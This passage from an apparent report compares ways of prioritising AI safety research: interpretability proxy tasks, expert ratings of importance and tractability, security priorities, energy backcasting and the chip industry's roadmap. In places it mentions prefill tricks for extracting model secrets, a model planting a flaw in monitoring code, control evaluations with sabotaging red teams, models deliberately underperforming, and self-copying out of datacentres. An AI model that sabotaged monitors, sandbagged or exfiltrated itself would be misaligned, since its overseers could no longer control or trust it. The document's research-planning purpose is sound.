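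Methods that work today may also fail on future models. One reader of the post gave the example of making a model begin its answer with words like "My secret plan is" and letting it continue. This is currently among the best ways to extract secrets, but a smarter model could detect the trick and avoid revealing anything. A team that ranked methods by their success on today's models would then have chosen the wrong one. The reader proposed studying models that researchers had deliberately taught about the trick, which would make the task more like future ones in one respect but also more artificial.

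Google DeepMind advises researchers to keep asking how their task could differ from the goal, and to replace the task when it no longer tracks the goal. This is sensible, but it relies on the researchers noticing in time. In 2024 the interpretability team was also using a stand-in, reconstruction error, for something it cared about, and the team took months to see how little it was learning.

### The argument over planned discovery

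The most forceful objection came from Richard Ngo, whose argument about AI systems with large, long-term goals was the basis for one of the stories of disaster. Commenting on Google DeepMind's post, Ngo said that thinking about theories of change, comparative advantage and results within ten years tends to steer people away from important science. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, certainly not before they had the theories. Ngo thinks open-ended curiosity and a desire to uncover deep truths often drive such discoveries.

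Ngo also complained that large parts of AI safety no longer even try to solve alignment, and listed safety cases as an example. When questioned, Ngo explained that the examples were mainly work whose results would be used to persuade politicians or company leaders. Ngo considered the interpretability team's new approach more principled than such work, but closer to engineering than to the fundamental science the field needs.

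Rohin Shah replied that many people believe such work can substantially reduce the risk, and that the vast majority of progress is incremental. Anyone who thinks incremental progress could be enough should generally favour it. Shah listed several lines of work that might make the difference between catastrophe and safety, including monitoring written reasoning, AI control and better human oversight, even if nobody could be certain beforehand that they would work. He added that what Ngo calls "engineering" includes much of what most people call science.

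By the end, the two were closer than they first appeared. Ngo does not believe that everyone will die unless somebody works out the principles of intelligence, and puts the chance of disaster below 50%. But Ngo thinks engineering reduces the risk only if people get lucky, and that it can easily do harm. Shah accepts that any project might backfire but expects the work as a whole to help. They disagree mainly about whether it is acceptable to rely on methods without knowing in advance that they will succeed. Oddly, Ngo is closer on this point to the people who write safety cases, because a developer with a safety case is supposed to know before release that its methods will succeed.

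Newton and Darwin are weak evidence for a research policy. People remember them because they succeeded, and nobody has counted the curious people of their time who found nothing. Shah's generalisation about incremental progress also came without a count. Historical studies that compare directed and undirected projects are a better guide than famous names.

Another commenter agreed that curiosity drives discovery but worried that encouraging even safety researchers to follow their interests could make AI more dangerous. The commenter's reason was that curiosity was arguably also the main force behind AI progress until money and power took over in recent years. Ngo answered that early AI researchers had been trying to understand thinking, and that the field put this aside when it began to scale up deep learning and chase measurable scores. On this account, the danger came from too little curiosity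 of the right kind, though Ngo admitted that it is easy to fit such a theory to events afterwards.

David Bau, a computer scientist who also studies the insides of language models, used the history of the telescope to defend curiosity in *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025). Around 1600, Venetian craftsmen were making spectacles, a practical use of glass. A Dutch spectacle-maker then applied for a patent on a spyglass, and in 1609 Galileo built a better one, which impressed the Venetian senate because it could show distant ships. Galileo later pointed it at the sky, for no practical reason, and saw the moons of Jupiter. A reader objected that Galileo was hardly idle, since he had long wrestled with the great scientific questions of his day. Bau agreed and added context about Copernicus. The revised story supports curiosity driven by a serious question, using an instrument that practical people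 had invented for other purposes.

The interpretability team grants that undirected science may produce a few very large successes that its own rules would miss, and its members disagree about how much of it to do. Its argument is about the next researcher to join the field. Many researchers find basic science more appealing, so the team expects too many to choose it. This resembles UK AISI's belief that researchers drift towards attractive problems, and it has the same weakness. The team admits that it is hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering is overcrowded.

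### What happened in 2026

Events since the post support the team's view of SAEs more clearly than its view of curiosity. Shah and Farquhar report that the team has helped put probes, the simple method that SAEs had failed to beat, into the systems that protect Gemini, Google's main AI model, from misuse. The team has also built AI agents that compare two versions of a model and show safety researchers what their techniques changed, and several alignment projects have used them. Both products are useful and came within a year or so of the change of direction. But this is the company's own account, and catching today's misuse is some way from making AGI safe. Nobody knows what the same people would have found if they had kept trying to reverse-engineer models.

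The ambitious researchers, who aim to understand models completely, have not had a breakthrough that would prove the team wrong, but a year is too short to judge a project that its supporters expect to take much longer. Barez and colleagues explain that these researchers think only complete understanding can rule out hidden failures, and note that detailed analysis of the largest models is expensive and sometimes impossible. Some of these researchers now build models that are easier to understand from the start, though it is unclear whether this will lead to full understanding. They have also accepted part of the case for measurement, and propose testing their explanations against loose standards first and stricter ones later. Google DeepMind would go further and judge the explanations by what they help people do.

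Models that reason in numbers instead of words may be a harder test for the team's approach. In December 2025 the team considered detecting deception in such models extremely important, but thought it difficult to study productively because nobody knew what the models would look like. When there is no good proxy task, the procedure offers little except waiting for better models. The wait was short. In June 2026 Engels, McDougall and colleagues studied a Google model that does more of its computation where people cannot read it, in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*

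*How transparent is DiffusionGemma and why it matters* estimates how long a chain of computation each model can carry out without producing anything readable. It reports that this chain is 28.6 times as long in DiffusionGemma as in the corresponding ordinary model, if one treats all of DiffusionGemma's intermediate steps as unreadable. According to the paper, researchers will need new ways to translate activations into ordinary language if future models get worse on such measures. But an AI translator can describe reasoning that the activations don't contain. Checking its translations may require the kind of basic understanding that the team had decided to pursue less, so this is where Ngo's side of the argument is most likely to be right.

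### What a safety argument would still need

The team's procedure resembles working backward from a safety case, but it makes hard problems easier to avoid. A team that starts from useful outcomes can choose the ones it knows how to help with, whereas a gap in a safety case still needs to be filled, however hard that is.

In a companion piece about which problems to work on, Google DeepMind's interpretability team says that interpretability is good at producing qualitative insights but weak on completeness and precision. The team therefore chooses theories of change that don't need high-confidence explanations, and sets aside the older hope of proving beyond reasonable doubt that a system is aligned.

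One of the team's priorities is to investigate suspicious incidents. Suppose that a model inserts a security flaw into the code a company uses to monitor its AI systems. The model might be scheming or merely confused, and the company should respond very differently in each case. Investigators need only enough evidence to explain this one action, whereas a safety case would need evidence that the model won't scheme in any situation where it could do serious harm. Methods for investigating incidents may eventually help provide that evidence, but the team's procedure does not require anyone to obtain it, or to check whether all the team's projects together would be enough.

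The two approaches can still lead to the same research. Feakins and colleagues, working on a safety argument, also concluded that a developer should find out whether a model knows it is being tested. Raising Sonnet's measured misalignment from 0% to 8% was enough to show that Anthropic's tests had gone wrong, so it was a success by Google DeepMind's standards. But to use the repaired tests in a safety case, a developer would also have to show how much of Sonnet's awareness of being tested remained, and how much of the 8% the steering had caused.

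## Ranking research areas by expert ratings of importance and tractability

Google DeepMind's interpretability team can choose among projects in a field it knows well, but a funder often has to compare fields that have little in common, such as chip security and learning theory. The importance, tractability and neglectedness (ITN) method uses those three factors to estimate how much good an extra dollar would do in each field, so funders can compare fields without first agreeing on a safety argument.

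### The formula

The method comes from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. According to *ITN framework*, a wiki entry on the movement's online forum, Holden Karnofsky developed it around 2013 at a grantmaking project that later became Open Philanthropy. Owen Cotton-Barratt turned it into a formula in late 2014. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, written for people choosing careers, divides the good done by an extra dollar into three parts:

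good done / extra dollar = (good done / share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar)

Importance is the good done per share of the problem solved, tractability is the share solved per percentage increase in resources, and neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources per extra dollar. Multiplying the three cancels the share solved and the percentage increase, which leaves good done per extra dollar.

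Suppose two problems would be equally valuable to solve, and doubling the spending on either would solve another 1% of it. One receives $10 million a year and the other $1 billion. An extra $1 million is a 10% increase for the neglected problem and a 0.1% increase for the crowded one, so it solves about 0.1% of the neglected problem and 0.001% of the crowded one, a hundredfold difference.

Neglectedness matters because people tend to take the best opportunities first, so later dollars achieve less. 80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, so every doubling of resources solves the same share of the problem. If progress is *k* ln *R*, where *R* is the amount of resources, an extra dollar adds about *k*/*R*. A funder can therefore divide by current spending instead of studying every remaining opportunity. The formula for combining importance, tractability and neglectedness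 would still hold if returns followed some other curve, but tractability would then change with spending, and the funder would learn much less from knowing *R*.

80,000 Hours estimates that the world spends about $300 billion a year on global health and less than $100 million on ending factory farming, so factory farming is more than a thousand times as neglected. Because factors can differ this much between problems, 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean ten times as much, and adds the scores instead of multiplying them.

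### Objections to it

Some critics would drop neglectedness. They argue that the effect of an extra dollar is what matters, and that the percentage increase in resources cancels out of the formula. That percentage is also infinite for any increase when nobody has yet spent anything on a problem. Defenders reply that current spending is usually easier to find than the effect of an extra dollar. Two health programmes, for example, may do similar good per patient but differ greatly in how much more money they can use. Defenders add that when spending is zero, a funder can estimate the effect of a dollar directly.

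People may also neglect a problem because it is too hard. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, which causes almost two thirds of ill health but gets little direct research, partly because many scientists doubt that they can do much about it. A low tractability score should account for this difficulty, but only if the rater knows why others have avoided the problem.

The assumption of diminishing returns is harder to defend for safety arguments. 80,000 Hours accepts that returns might increase at very small scales but considers this unusual. However, all the premises of a safety case have to hold, so evidence for one premise of UK AISI's debate sketch may be worth little if the others never get any, and a great deal if the others already have it. A method that scores each problem separately cannot represent this dependence.

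The ranking also depends on how people divide the field. Malaria, for example, will look more pressing than global health because it is an especially promising part of global health. Someone who wants to promote a topic can therefore define it narrowly. 80,000 Hours tells readers to define each problem carefully and use the same definition for every factor. This makes the scores consistent, but it doesn't show which division is right.

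Much of the work on a problem may come from people with other aims. Most progress on ageing, for example, probably comes from general biomedical research. 80,000 Hours counts only direct effort under neglectedness and lowers the tractability score to account for indirect effort. It has no general way to account for future effort. ARIA faced this problem with its machine learning award when commercial developers began producing much of what the award was meant to fund.

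### The 2025 survey

Tractability is usually the hardest factor to score because it requires a forecast. When a problem needs new techniques, 80,000 Hours relies on judgement, preferably from a survey of experts. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, ran such a survey for AI safety and published it in May 2025 as *Expert Survey*.

IAPS divided technical research into 105 areas, based largely on a 2024 review of the problems with large language models, and about 15 specialists suggested changes. It then invited 515 researchers to rate the areas, starting with people whose papers it had chosen as examples of work in each one. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 responded. They rated only the categories they knew, producing 546 assessments, or about five per area.

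Respondents rated importance by how strongly they agreed that solving an area's main problems, and putting the solutions into practice, would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. Severe harm meant more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. They rated tractability by how strongly they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would lead to "significant, measurable advancements". Both scales ran from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). IAPS multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25.

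| Area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for help with CBRN weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
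| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| Detecting hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |

The order of the top areas is fragile. If one of the three people who rated the importance of forecasting had given it a 4 instead of a 5, forecasting would have dropped to third place. The result for hidden abilities is much more reliable, because 16 people rated it and they largely agreed. The general preference for testing and monitoring is also more believable than any single area's rank, since nine of the top 15 areas are about evaluating, detecting or monitoring harm. IAPS says readers should treat the results as directional.

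The recruiting method may also have affected the results. People whose papers illustrate an area are well placed to judge it, but they may think highly of it. Because the survey was anonymous, IAPS could not check whether respondents favoured their own work.

IAPS did not ask about neglectedness, but its tractability question partly captures it. In the ITN formula, tractability times neglectedness is the share of a problem that an extra dollar would solve. IAPS asked what an extra $10 million would achieve, so respondents who knew that an area was crowded should already have rated its tractability lower. A separate neglectedness score might have counted crowding twice.

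IAPS concluded that research on testing for dangerous capabilities had too little money for its importance, but it had neither told respondents how much money each area was already receiving nor collected the figures itself. Of the 31 respondents who favoured such work, five had written that the main obstacle was a lack of funding for talented people. A rough count of the people working in each area would have been better evidence. *The AI infrastructure security shortlist*, for example, estimates that about 120 people have significantly advanced the security fields it covers with existential risk in mind, equivalent to perhaps 40 to 60 people working full time.

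The rating scale also hides large differences. A respondent may strongly agree that two areas are important even if they think one could prevent a few hundred deaths and the other could prevent human extinction. The highest promise score is only about four and a half times the lowest, whereas 80,000 Hours expects problems to differ by factors of thousands. A funder can use the scores to rank areas roughly, but not to decide how much more to spend on one than another.

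IAPS left 29 of the 105 areas unscored because fewer than three people had rated their importance or tractability. These include everything on fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy, as well as tests of whether AI can automate AI research. UK AISI's debate sketch is about a system that does AI research. Respondents also suggested 16 research directions that the list had left out, but nobody rated them.

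### Important areas that $10 million would not fix

IAPS picked out eight areas that respondents considered highly important but not tractable with $10 million over two years. Six concern security:

- controlling access to a model
- protecting its hardware and software supply chain
- protecting its weights, the numbers that make up a trained network
- keeping the model from copying itself elsewhere
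- detecting tampering with the model or its training data
- confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect data and code while a computer is working on them

The other two are understanding how models reason and eliciting their latent knowledge. The full table has a ninth area, iterated amplification. IAPS seems to have left it out of its summary because it is neither security engineering nor the study of how models work.

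"Not tractable" is a strong label for these ratings, since only access control and preventing a model from copying itself averaged below 3, the neutral point. Understanding how models reason scored 3.5 and still ranked 12th overall, so it is listed both among the most promising areas and among those that $10 million would not fix.

The definitions partly determine which areas end up in this group. Tractability is rated by what $10 million could do in two years, so a security programme that needs $100 million and five years will score badly even if everyone expects it to succeed. When areas are ranked by importance alone, access control rises from 44th to joint third. IAPS chose the limits to help funders with near-term decisions, and it recommends larger programmes lasting two to five years for the security areas. A government that read only the ranking would be judging these areas by what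 a much smaller budget could achieve.

### What became of the debate sketch's priorities

The survey offers a separate opinion on the problems UK AISI listed. The two lists use different categories, and the matches here are approximate.

| What the debate sketch needs | Closest area in the survey | Rank out of 76 | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A training method that rewards correct answers | Debate | 32 | 4.10 (10) | 3.50 (10) |
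| Evidence that the system is not holding back | Detecting hidden or unmeasured abilities | 6 | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) |
| A theory of where training ends up | Implicit bias of optimisation algorithms | 75 | 2.67 (3) | 2.33 (3) |
| A datacentre the system cannot escape | Preventing a model from copying itself elsewhere | 58 | 4.00 (4) | 2.75 (4) |

The closest agreement between the survey and the sketch is about systems that underperform on purpose. The survey's description of hidden abilities includes models that deliberately do badly on tests, and exploration hacking is much the same behaviour during training. But respondents were judging whether $10 million would bring measurable progress, while the sketch requires a guarantee that the system has not missed much reward. Research could make measurable progress on detecting hidden abilities without providing that guarantee.

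Scalable oversight ranked much lower than its place in the sketch would suggest. Debate ranked highest of its five areas, and the others came 43rd, 47th, 63rd and 69th. The limits on money and time explain only a little of this, because debate would rise only to 27th if the ranking used importance alone. Respondents agreed on average that solving debate would significantly reduce the risk, but they agreed at least as strongly about many other areas.

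The disagreement about theory is larger. The six areas of safety theory, which include decision theory and formal verification, ranked between 45th and 72nd. Research on why deep learning works took the last three places. One of these areas is the implicit bias of optimisation algorithms, meaning which of many possible solutions a training process tends to find. That seems close to the sketch's question of whether training will bring debaters near an equilibrium.

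Respondents gave all four areas of deep learning theory low marks for importance, even though they thought $10 million would do more for two of them than for access control. Lack of money therefore does not explain these scores. Part of the reason may be that the survey asked about each area by itself. A theorem about training prevents no harm until someone uses it to build or check a safer system. Someone working backward from a safety argument would value the theorem for helping to complete that argument, but a respondent who sees "implicit bias of optimisation algorithms" on a list has no such argument to judge it by.

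This does not show that UK AISI was right, because ratings would be low if the field underrates theory, as UK AISI suspects, but also if theory deserves to rank low. Only three people rated each area of deep learning theory, and they may have had good reasons to doubt that the results would ever apply to real models. Even the specialists disagree, and the survey's widest split was over building AI systems whose safety people can verify, the approach behind ARIA's programme, although 12 people rated it.

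The security ratings point to another weakness in the sketch, which takes a sealed datacentre for granted. Respondents considered it important to stop models from copying themselves elsewhere, but doubted that $10 million would achieve much. If they are right, sealing the datacentre may itself need years of research. A broad list can reveal this sort of omission because it isn't built around one argument.

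### An earlier table and a funder's choices

In 2022, before ChatGPT was released, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside rated 12 research areas on importance, neglectedness and tractability. They gave each area one to three dots on each factor and briefly explained every rating. Nine of the 12 got three dots for importance, so the areas differ mostly in neglectedness and tractability.

Multiplying each area's dots puts four areas in a tie for first place, with 18 out of 27: making models averse to gaining power, making them honest, teaching them to make moral decisions, and using machine learning to defend against hackers. Transparency, which includes interpretability, comes last with 3. Hendrycks and Woodside considered it very important, but the field was already well funded and had repeatedly missed its goals. Google DeepMind's later disappointment with reverse-engineering models fits that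 judgement, though its simple probes have since become useful.

The ratings in the table are two people's opinions. They published criticisms of every area alongside the ratings, so readers can see where they might disagree. But their evidence that an area was neglected was often just that only a handful of people were working on it. They were also working on power-aversion, which tied for first. The 12 areas don't include scalable oversight because they limited the list to problems that suited experiments on existing models and that researchers could study without making AI more capable in general.

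That second restriction addresses a danger that the three dots leave out. A dollar spent on safety research can do net harm if the research also speeds up dangerous capabilities. One respondent to the IAPS survey worried about this in the top-ranked area, because learning to forecast new abilities might help developers produce them.

By 2025 Open Philanthropy, a major funder, was choosing areas without publishing any scores. *TAIS RFP* (2025), the guide to its call for technical AI safety proposals, describes 21 areas, with stars on its favourites and daggers on those where a proposal would have to be unusually good. *Expert Survey* reports that Open Philanthropy planned to spend $40 million. Spread evenly, that would be less than $2 million per area, so a rating of what $10 million could achieve would have given it little information about its actual options.

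Control evaluations, one of the starred areas, ranked 15th in the survey. In these evaluations, a red team controls the AI models in a system and tries to sabotage its work, while a blue team tries to get useful work done safely or catch the sabotage. Open Philanthropy suggests testing debate and other oversight methods this way. A funder could therefore learn something about debate without first deciding whether to prioritize it.

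The guide also shows that a funder can set priorities within a research area. Another starred topic is finding inputs that make models break their developers' rules. Open Philanthropy wants cases in which a model competently pursues a harmful goal, not ones in which it misunderstands or makes a mistake, because it expects mistakes to become rarer as developers make models more capable. This is a judgement about how neglected a problem will be. ARIA made that kind of judgement too late, and IAPS did not ask for it in its survey. Open Philanthropy's judgement applies to only part of the topic, so a single score for the whole topic would not have shown it.

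### Important or cost-effective

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, put neglectedness into the calculation explicitly. Their agenda comes mainly from RAND, an American research organisation, and Irregular, an AI security company. Five interviews helped them draw up 60 possible projects. Fourteen experts at a workshop then suggested more and rated the importance of each project, seven others estimated the effort required, and researchers searched for existing work. The formula was:

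cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

Adding 1 counts the proposed project itself and avoids dividing by zero when nobody has started. A project with one existing competitor therefore gets half the score of an otherwise identical project with none. Gekker and colleagues justify this by dividing the value equally among all the projects, including the new one. But that gives a newcomer an average share of the credit, while a funder wants to know what the newcomer would add. A fourth guide to the same subject might add almost nothing and still get credit for a quarter of the value.

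| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter theft and sabotage of AI | 46.89 | 0.18 |
| Rules for what AI agents may do and access | 46.00 | 0.03 |
| Confidential computing | 42.73 | 0.02 |
| Ways to audit the security of AI companies and systems | 36.83 | 1.74 |
| Specifications for expert red-teaming | 18.00 | 1.27 |
| Public collection of security guidance and training materials | 8.75 | 2.29 |

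Only the auditing project is in the top ten on both measures. The experts rated confidential computing almost five times as important as the collection of guidance, but the collection's cost-effectiveness score was roughly a hundred times as high. Under the formula, this means confidential computing scored several hundred times higher on effort and existing work combined. The IAPS respondents similarly saw confidential computing as important but hard to advance with a modest budget.

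The order within the importance list is less reliable. The experts used a five-point scale, which Gekker and colleagues converted to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 to match the descriptions of the points. This avoids the compression in the IAPS scores but gives the top rating a very large weight. With 14 raters, one rater changing a 4 to a 5 would raise a project's average by more than six points, and fewer than six points separate first place from fifth. The large differences in cost-effectiveness would remain after such a change.

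Irregular's researchers helped design the process, and the company sells red-teaming and auditing, which both do well on cost-effectiveness. Gekker and colleagues disclose this and had independent reviewers look for bias. They admit that their search for existing work missed confidential projects. This could make security look more neglected than it is, because companies and governments have reasons to keep security work secret.

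Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) explains that the most cost-effective projects provide basic tools the field lacks, while the most important ones tend to need governments, large institutions or deep technical research. A small charity could reasonably build the collection of guidance and leave confidential computing to someone else. But if every funder reasons this way, the expensive work will wait until the cheap work is finished. A developer relying on the debate sketch would need a secure datacentre by the time the system was ready, even if that work scored poorly per dollar.

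## Backcasting in energy policy and roadmaps in the semiconductor industry

A cost-effectiveness score doesn't include a deadline. Energy planners and chipmakers have long needed deadlines because power stations and chip factories take years to plan and build. Energy planners developed backcasting, which starts from a desired future, while chipmakers wrote a technology roadmap, which starts from targets that follow a trend. Both methods are old enough that we can check some of their results.

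### Planning from a desired future

In the early 1970s, energy planners usually assumed demand would keep growing as it had, then worked out how many large power plants it would take to meet it. In 1976 the American physicist Amory Lovins proposed describing a desirable energy system first, then working back to the policies that would lead to it. *Backcasting for a sustainable future* (Quist, 2007) explains that Lovins thought future demand depended mainly on policies people were choosing at the time. If so, a forecast of rising demand can help bring the rise about, because a government that has paid for new power stations will want people to use the electricity.

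Lovins called his preferred future for the United States the soft path, which combined efficient use of energy with a gradual move to renewable sources. On the conventional path, American energy use would have reached about 160 quadrillion British thermal units in 2000, while on the soft path it would have stayed near 100. The actual figure was about 99, but renewable sources supplied far less of it than Lovins had hoped. High oil prices also held down demand, so the result is weak evidence about how good his method was.

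John Robinson, a Canadian researcher, named the method in *Energy backcasting* (1982). Wilson, Tansey and Leroy, in *Integrated Backcasting*, describe the early studies as tests of feasibility, in which analysts took experts' description of a desirable future and asked whether a country could get there. Robinson did not intend to produce blueprints. He wanted governments to see what each possible future would require and what its side effects would be. By 1990 his procedure, as Quist summarises it, had six steps:

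1. Decide what the study is meant to achieve.
2. Set the goals, limits and targets that the future must satisfy.
3. Describe the present system, including the materials that flow through it.
4. List the outside factors that the planners have to take as given.
5. Construct a scenario that satisfies the goals.
6. Work out the scenario's social, economic and environmental effects, and go back to step 5 if it turns out to be physically impossible or harmful.

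Suppose a country emits 100 units of pollution a year and emissions are falling by 1% a year. A forecaster would predict about 74 units in thirty years. A backcaster might start from a goal of 20 units, calculate that emissions have to fall by more than 5% a year, and look for measures that could achieve this. Some of those measures, such as replacing the housing stock, would have to begin almost at once. The forecast is still useful because it shows how far the present trend falls short of the goal. Two Swedish researchers, Mattias Höjer and Lars-Göran Mattsson, made this comparison a formal step and recommended backcasting only when the best forecasts miss the goal.

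In 1996 Karl Dreborg, also in Sweden, argued that backcasting suits a complex, persistent problem that requires major change to solve. Present trends should be part of the problem, and markets should be unable to solve it because some of the costs fall on outsiders. There should also be enough time to develop radical alternatives. AI safety seems to meet all these conditions except perhaps the last. Dutch planners typically looked 40 or 50 years ahead, but few people who work on AI safety expect to have that long.

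### Three Dutch exercises, years later

The Dutch government began using backcasting on a large scale in 1993, with its Sustainable Technology Development programme. Its planners assumed that by about 2040 people would have to meet their needs with one twentieth of the environmental damage per unit of consumption. This figure assumes that the population doubles, wealth per person grows fivefold and total damage has to halve (2 × 5 × 2 = 20). Researchers disputed the factor and how to measure it, but it gave every project the same demanding goal.

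One project envisioned a Netherlands in which new protein foods from non-animal sources had replaced 40% of meat by 2040 (TU Delft, 2007). Some 30 researchers from nine institutes worked out what changes in culture, institutions and technology this would require, and who would have to make them. The government and food companies shared the cost.

Quist used interviews and documents to study what had become of this project and two others five to ten years after they finished. One of the others concerned rural land that would serve farming, nature, recreation and water management together, and the other concerned sustainable ways for households to shop, cook and eat. All three had brought together people from business, research, government and public interest groups, and had produced desirable visions and a list of next steps.

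The household project led to very little. The other two led to a good deal of further work, mostly research, and the protein project also led companies to develop and sell products. Government supplied most of the money in both. Even so, Quist judged that the activity was still confined to niches, which were at best first steps towards changing how the country produced food or used land.

He attributed the difference largely to how the projects were run. It helped to have one vision instead of several, participants who contributed money as well as time, someone to champion the vision afterwards, and protection from senior people in the organisations involved. A strong focus on academic results made follow-up less likely. Events outside a project also mattered, but differently in each case.

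Three cases are too few to separate this many causes. Quist had also worked on the protein and household projects himself, so he knew them well but was not a detached judge. More importantly, he had no comparison group, and Dutch companies might have developed meat substitutes without the exercise. He also measured whether activity followed, not whether it was the right activity. The study supports the modest conclusion that a good vision and a list of next steps are not enough to get the work done.

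Quist also found that the backward step was the least developed part of backcasting. Of four approaches he compared, two had a separate step for looking back from the future, but neither gave a clear method for it. The planners had techniques for running workshops, building scenarios and estimating effects, but they mostly relied on asking participants good questions to get from the vision to the present. Working backward is stricter in a safety case, because each premise has to support the claim above it, and a critic can point to a step that doesn't follow.

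### The chip industry's timetable

Chipmakers agreed on their goals more easily. The Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, published national roadmaps in 1992, 1994 and 1997, then invited Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan to join. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001), or ITRS, was the work of 839 volunteers in twelve fields, including chip design, testing and lithography (printing patterns onto silicon). More than half worked for chipmakers, and most of the rest came from suppliers, universities and research institutes.

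A central committee set the main targets, partly on economic grounds. Customers had come to expect twice as many functions on a chip every two years at the same price, so the cost per function had to fall by about 29% a year. The committee worked out what sizes, speeds and voltages this would require for every year up to 2007, and for 2010, 2013 and 2016. Each group of specialists then worked out what its own field would have to deliver. The committee wanted to set the targets itself because specialists tended to be cautious about their own fields.

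The tables used colours to show how far the industry was from each target. White meant manufacturers knew of a solution and were refining it. Yellow meant they knew of one, and red meant nobody knew of a solution they could manufacture. A red target was called a red brick, and together the red targets formed the "red brick wall", where progress would stop without a breakthrough. Kahng (2002), who worked on the design chapter, also defined a red brick as anything that required billions of dollars in research and development.

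The 1999 roadmap placed the wall at 2005. The 2001 roadmap moved it to 2003, because the industry was advancing faster than planned and reaching the difficult targets sooner. The 2001 roadmap also distinguished between red targets that the industry was expected to meet eventually, perhaps late, and those it was expected never to meet, either because engineers would find a way round them or because progress would end. It warned readers that it would be "a serious mistake" to treat every number as certain whatever its colour.

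One red target concerned the thin insulating layer that separates a transistor's control electrode, or gate, from the silicon below. As transistors shrank, this layer had to become thinner, until it was only a few atoms thick and current leaked through it. Semiconductor Digest reports that the 2001 tables marked this item red from 2005 onward, until a satisfactory new material or another solution was developed. Intel began selling processors with a hafnium-based insulator in late 2007. The roadmap groups had identified the right gap, but they were off by a couple of years and had expected low-power chips to need such a material first, while Intel used it first in fast processors. Chipmakers had strong reasons of their own to look for the material, so it is hard to tell how much the red mark helped.

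The roadmap was meant to show when the industry would run into each barrier, while leaving engineers to decide how to meet the targets. It listed a few possible solutions as examples, with a note that the list was neither complete nor an endorsement. UK AISI's debate sketch instead fixed a method first and then listed the problems that method has to overcome.

A full revision came out every two years, and the groups corrected the tables in the years between. They changed more than 100 tables in 2002. The 2003 edition of the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* extended the targets to 2018 but did not bring them forward again, because the industry was in the worst recession in its history.

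### The clock speed that never arrived

Many of the 2001 projections can now be compared with what happened. The table shows four of them, with rounded outcomes.

| Measure | 2001 | Projected for 2010 | Projected for 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor clock speed | 1.7 GHz | 11.5 GHz | 28.8 GHz | 3 to 4 GHz in 2010, about 4 GHz in 2016 |
| Supply voltage of fast chips | 1.1 V | 0.6 V | 0.4 V | Roughly 1 V throughout |
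| Half the spacing of lines in memory chips | 130 nm | 45 nm | 22 nm | On time or slightly early |
| Diameter of silicon wafers | 300 mm | 300 mm | 450 mm | Still 300 mm |

The clock speeds are for desktop processors. A few mainframe chips ran faster, at just over 5 GHz. The ITRS figure was for signals within a small area of the chip, which can run faster than signals that cross the whole chip. Neither comes close to explaining a sevenfold error by 2016.

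The error came mainly from the voltage. The power a chip uses to switch its transistors is proportional to *CV*²*f*, where *C* is the electrical capacitance being switched, *V* is the voltage and *f* is the clock speed. For decades, engineers had lowered the voltage as transistors shrank, which kept heat manageable as clock speeds rose. In the early 2000s they could no longer lower it as before, because transistors that switch at lower voltages also leak more current when they are off. The roadmap's power limit for a fast processor was 130 watts in 2001. Raising that processor's clock speed to 11.5 GHz without lowering the voltage or the capacitance would have required nearly 900 watts, far more than anyone could cool in a desktop computer.

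The working groups listed leakage among the industry's greatest challenges in the same edition that projected 28.8 GHz. But the clock speed in one table depended on a voltage in another, and that voltage depended on solving the leakage problem. A reader who looked only at the clock speeds would have seen a smooth upward trend.

Kahng's slides include a more cautious scenario, in which clocks get faster only because transistors get smaller, with no further gains from better design. Clock speed doubles every four years until 2005 and every six years after that, reaching 3.4 GHz in 2005, about 6 GHz in 2010 and about 12 GHz in 2016. The forecast was close for 2005 but still three times too high for 2016, because it assumed that growth would slow, not end.

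Intel cancelled its next generation of very fast single-core processors in 2004, largely because of heat, and the industry turned to putting several cores on one chip. Customers had wanted more computing, and a faster clock was only one way to provide it. The roadmap did not sharply reduce its clock-speed projections until about 2007, even though its tables were updated every year, so regular updates were not enough to get the trend questioned promptly.

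The larger wafers failed for a different reason. The 2001 roadmap expressed doubt that manufacturers could grow wide enough silicon crystals at a reasonable cost, and called for research on this. Suppliers did make 450 mm wafers, but chipmakers and equipment makers never agreed to pay for the new factories and tools. As with ARIA's plan, the forecast depended on what other organisations chose to do.

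### Why the chipmakers stopped

Associations from the five regions still sponsored the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2011), but the final edition came out in 2016. By then the roadmap projected that transistors would stop shrinking in the early 2020s. The IEEE, an engineering society, started a successor that covers whole computing systems as well as chips, and the American trade association made its own research plans.

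The industry had also become much more concentrated, going from about twenty companies making the most advanced logic chips in 2001 to four by 2016. The 2001 roadmap had already noted that few people in the industry could imagine affording another fifteen years of rising factory costs. When there were many chipmakers, suppliers used a shared timetable to learn what to develop and to be assured that somebody would buy it. With only four, suppliers could ask each one, and the chipmakers had less to gain from telling their rivals what they needed.

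Their needs had also diverged, since a phone chip must save power, while a data centre chip can use more if it does more work. Even in 2001, the industry was beginning to lose its single measure of progress. It had named each generation after the spacing of lines in memory chips, but processor makers were shrinking their gates faster than that spacing. The tables therefore listed four different sizes, and a working group could use any of them as its reference.

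### Two plans for AI developers

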